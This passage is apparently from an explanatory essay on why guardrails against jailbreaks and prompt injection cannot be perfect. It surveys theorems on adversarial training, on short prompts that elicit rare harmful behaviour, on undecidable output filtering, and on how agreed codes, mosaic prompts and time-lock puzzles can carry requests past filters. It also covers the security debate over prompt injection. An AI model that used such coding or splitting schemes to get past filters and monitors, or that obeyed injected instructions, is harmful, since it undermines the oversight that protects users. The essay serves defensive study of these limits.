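The type of data also matters. In a second setting, every number is either +1 or −1, so the learner can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding, and one example is enough again. Text is also made of separate symbols, but a prompt attacker can replace whole sentences, and rounding cannot undo that. So neither setting gives a usable estimate of how many prompt attacks a developer needs.

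Enough examples do bring robustness, so the result also doesn't prove that robustness is impossible. It helps explain why, in the researchers' experiments with small photographs, their adversarially trained classifier correctly classified nearly all attacked images from its training set but only 47% of attacked images it had not seen. It classified about 87% of unaltered new images correctly.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, replied that most of the extra examples need no labels. That helps less with prompt injections, because researchers can easily label attacks they planted themselves but lack examples of unfamiliar strategies.

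Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in similar simple settings, more training data can widen the gap in accuracy on unaltered inputs between adversarially trained classifiers and normal ones. The result doesn't concern resistance to attack, but it is a reason to measure benign utility again whenever the training set grows.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

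Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊.

In the example of the cruel poem, P₋ would write it and P₊ would decline. Safety training makes *α* small. But a prompt *s* changes the balance, and the odds in favour of P₋ become

[*α* ÷ (1 − *α*)] × [P₋(*s*) ÷ P₊(*s*)].

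Text that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore brings the bad part forward. Let *β* measure how strongly each sentence of such text does this, so that on average a sentence multiplies the odds by about *e*^*β*. The theorem guarantees that some prompt of about

(1/*β*)(log 1/*α* + log 1/*η* + log 4)

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, where *η* is the remaining gap on a behaviour scale from −1 to 1.

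Suppose *β* is 5 and *η* is 0.1. If *α* is one in a million, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. If training makes the behaviour another million times rarer, it gives 6.3. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds less than one sentence. A protective system prompt helps more, because the length in the guarantee grows in proportion to the prompt's length. In a test on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023, the formula predicted about three sentences, close to what the researchers observed.

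The paper's summary applies this to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the theorem also requires the bad part of the model, P₋, to behave badly after every possible prompt and to stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract these parts from a real model to check, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained stand-ins. The theorem would not apply if training broke up the bad part instead of only making it rare.

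The theorem also fits some attacks better than others, because it relies on scoring each output sentence on its own. That works for a cruel poem, but whether a sentence rating a candidate nine out of ten is good or bad depends on the candidate's CV.

The theorem bounds the prompt's length, not the effort of searching for it, so a prompt may exist that nobody can find. But people can easily write prompts of a few sentences by hand, and a length limit strict enough to exclude them would make most assistants useless.

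Wolf and colleagues also suspect that safety training can make attacks easier by making bad behaviour rarer but more distinct. Their estimate of *β* was about five times higher for the chat model than for the same model before that training. If, for illustration, training cut *α* from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised *β* from 4 to 20, the guaranteed length would fall from 2.6 sentences to 1.2. They leave this as a conjecture, and later models' better test results give some reason to doubt that it holds in general.

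### Judging text by its meaning

A filter might have to decide whether a program is harmful before anyone runs it. A program could perform a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever ends. A filter that judged every such program correctly could tell whether any given calculation ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, to show that no filter can correctly sort all programs by what they do.

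As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and models write answers of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts break the policy. An algorithm can check a text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it would ever delete a file. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle, but no general method can construct it from the length limit alone.

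Amer and colleagues also show that the theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error. For any fixed mix of outputs, a filter can block everything forbidden while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of the rest. Even if no filter can enforce a policy perfectly, one can therefore still exist that rarely errs on ordinary traffic.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does not depend on unlimited length. If a user and a model agree on a code, the word "tomato" can stand for anything. A filter that checks only the answer, without access to the code, cannot distinguish a harmless "tomato" from a forbidden message. To guarantee blocking every forbidden message, it would have to block every answer.

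This proof makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any code the user describes.
- A coded message counts as forbidden if the user can decode it.
- The filter sees the answer but not the conversation that set up the code.

Current models only partly meet the first assumption. For example, disguising answers substantially reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy in Anthropic's tests. The third assumption does not hold for Anthropic's newer classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters, though they expect the difficulty with programs to remain.

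A more capable filter would not help against a code that is new to it. Greater capability alone would also not help against what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts, in which a user collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives all the pieces together. However, the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and a provider that reviews an account's whole history may notice the pattern.

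### Filters weaker than the model

A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that is quick to make but takes a fixed, much longer time to open, even on many machines at once. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use such puzzles in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* to prove a limit on input filters. If a model has time to open a puzzle but its filter does not, a request inside the puzzle can reach the model without the filter reading it.

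Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of attack prompts for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacks from the harmless prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, that the filter cannot see inside the model, and that the model opens such a puzzle and obeys the instructions inside.

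The last assumption has the weakest connection to real systems. Ball and colleagues build a model that behaves this way and concede that its behaviour may look contrived. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) therefore has a broader headline than the theorem supports, since the theorem proves only that such a model exists.

Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body filtering a model it cannot inspect needs a method that works for all models, so one counterexample is enough to rule that method out. This is a good argument for giving regulators access to a model's internals, but it applies less to a company that can test its own model. They also note that in 2016 attackers stole over $60 million in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, through a flaw that had once seemed just as artificial, though one such case doesn't make this flaw likely.

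A developer could instead use a filter as capable as the model. The main theorem would not apply, because it covers only filters faster than the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer could then use the filter in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. The objection is reasonable, but they overlook that two systems can fail on different attacks.

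In practice, few developers run such filters on everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues note in the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that guard models are usually far smaller than the models they protect, because large ones add delay and cost. The theorem still applies if a small filter chooses which prompts a large one examines, since the small filter cannot tell which ones to pass on. It does not apply to a probe on the main model's activations, even though the probe needs very little computing, because the probe has access to the model's internal state. Testing is still needed to find out whether the probe recognises the request.

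A separate theorem covers output filters, including ones with more computing time than the model. It applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, as in the researchers' example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason to stop searching responses for a company's secret keys.

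Other filters rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that if such a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and always makes similar changes to similar prompts, it must leave some borderline prompt unrepaired. The proof does not apply to a detector that either passes or blocks each prompt, because such a detector can pass one prompt and block another that is nearly identical.

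### What a higher cost to attackers is worth

A defence can be worth having even if some attack always gets through. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

*q* × *s* × *L*,

where *q* is the share of uses by attackers, *s* their chance of success and *L* the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of those succeed and each success costs at least £2,000, the expected loss is at least 10p per use, or £100,000 over a million uses. Halving the attackers' success rate halves this figure. Making fewer errors on ordinary prompts does not change it, because attackers choose their own.

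This reply is consistent with all four theorems. In Schmidt and colleagues' setting, extra training examples increase robustness. In Ball and colleagues' setting, giving the filter more computing time forces an attacker to use a puzzle that the model also takes longer to solve.

How much it helps to make attacks harder depends on whether each attacker has to do the extra work. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* describes a public test of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025. After five days, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Five days is enough to discourage a casual user, but anyone who publishes a universal jailbreak saves other attackers the work until the developer blocks it.

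Apostol Vassilev of NIST has published another proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST recommends continuous testing and updating instead of a single fix, and does not conclude that hardening is futile. Verik Editorial's *The Proof That Was Published* describes Vassilev's goal as making a new exploit require more resources to find than an attacker has.

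Limits on actions avoid the need to judge text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful actions missing from the list, or cases where handing over the text is itself the harm, as with the cruel poem.

### A flaw in the architecture or a shrinking problem

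The theorems don't settle a more practical dispute about prompt injection. Some security specialists regard prompt injection as a flaw in how current language models work, while others expect better training to keep reducing it.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the first view. The NCSC post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the practical conclusion that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

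Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, agrees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel traces the problem to the single sequence of tokens that a model receives. Fogel wants developers to concentrate on containing an agent after an injection succeeds, but warns that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

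OpenAI is the clearest example of the second approach, since it generates new injections automatically and trains successive models on them. Sizhe Chen and colleagues, who developed SecAlign and SecPO, have also kept lowering attack success by changing how they train models. Boris Cherny of Anthropic is optimistic too, but about training combined with other safeguards. An interviewee in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* is more cautious, saying that leading models are "much harder to prompt-inject now" but perhaps not hard enough for highly sensitive uses. In the same article Cui, a researcher hired by Anthropic and other developers as a red-teamer, responds that better training does not fully solve the problem, because red-teamers will always miss some attacks before release.

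Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. David C doubts that injection will ever disappear, which is compatible with OpenAI's falling attack rates. The two sides differ more over whether a low measured rate justifies giving an agent access to something valuable. David C's side has the stronger argument for now, because the measured rate depends so much on the attacker, as the tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed.

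A new architecture may not stop every attack either, because none of the four theorems depends on instructions and data sharing one stream. Separating them perfectly would remove one important cause of injections, since a command planted in a CV would have no authority. Jailbreaks and false information would still need other defences, because a user could still ask for the cruel poem through the instruction channel and a candidate could still lie about their experience.
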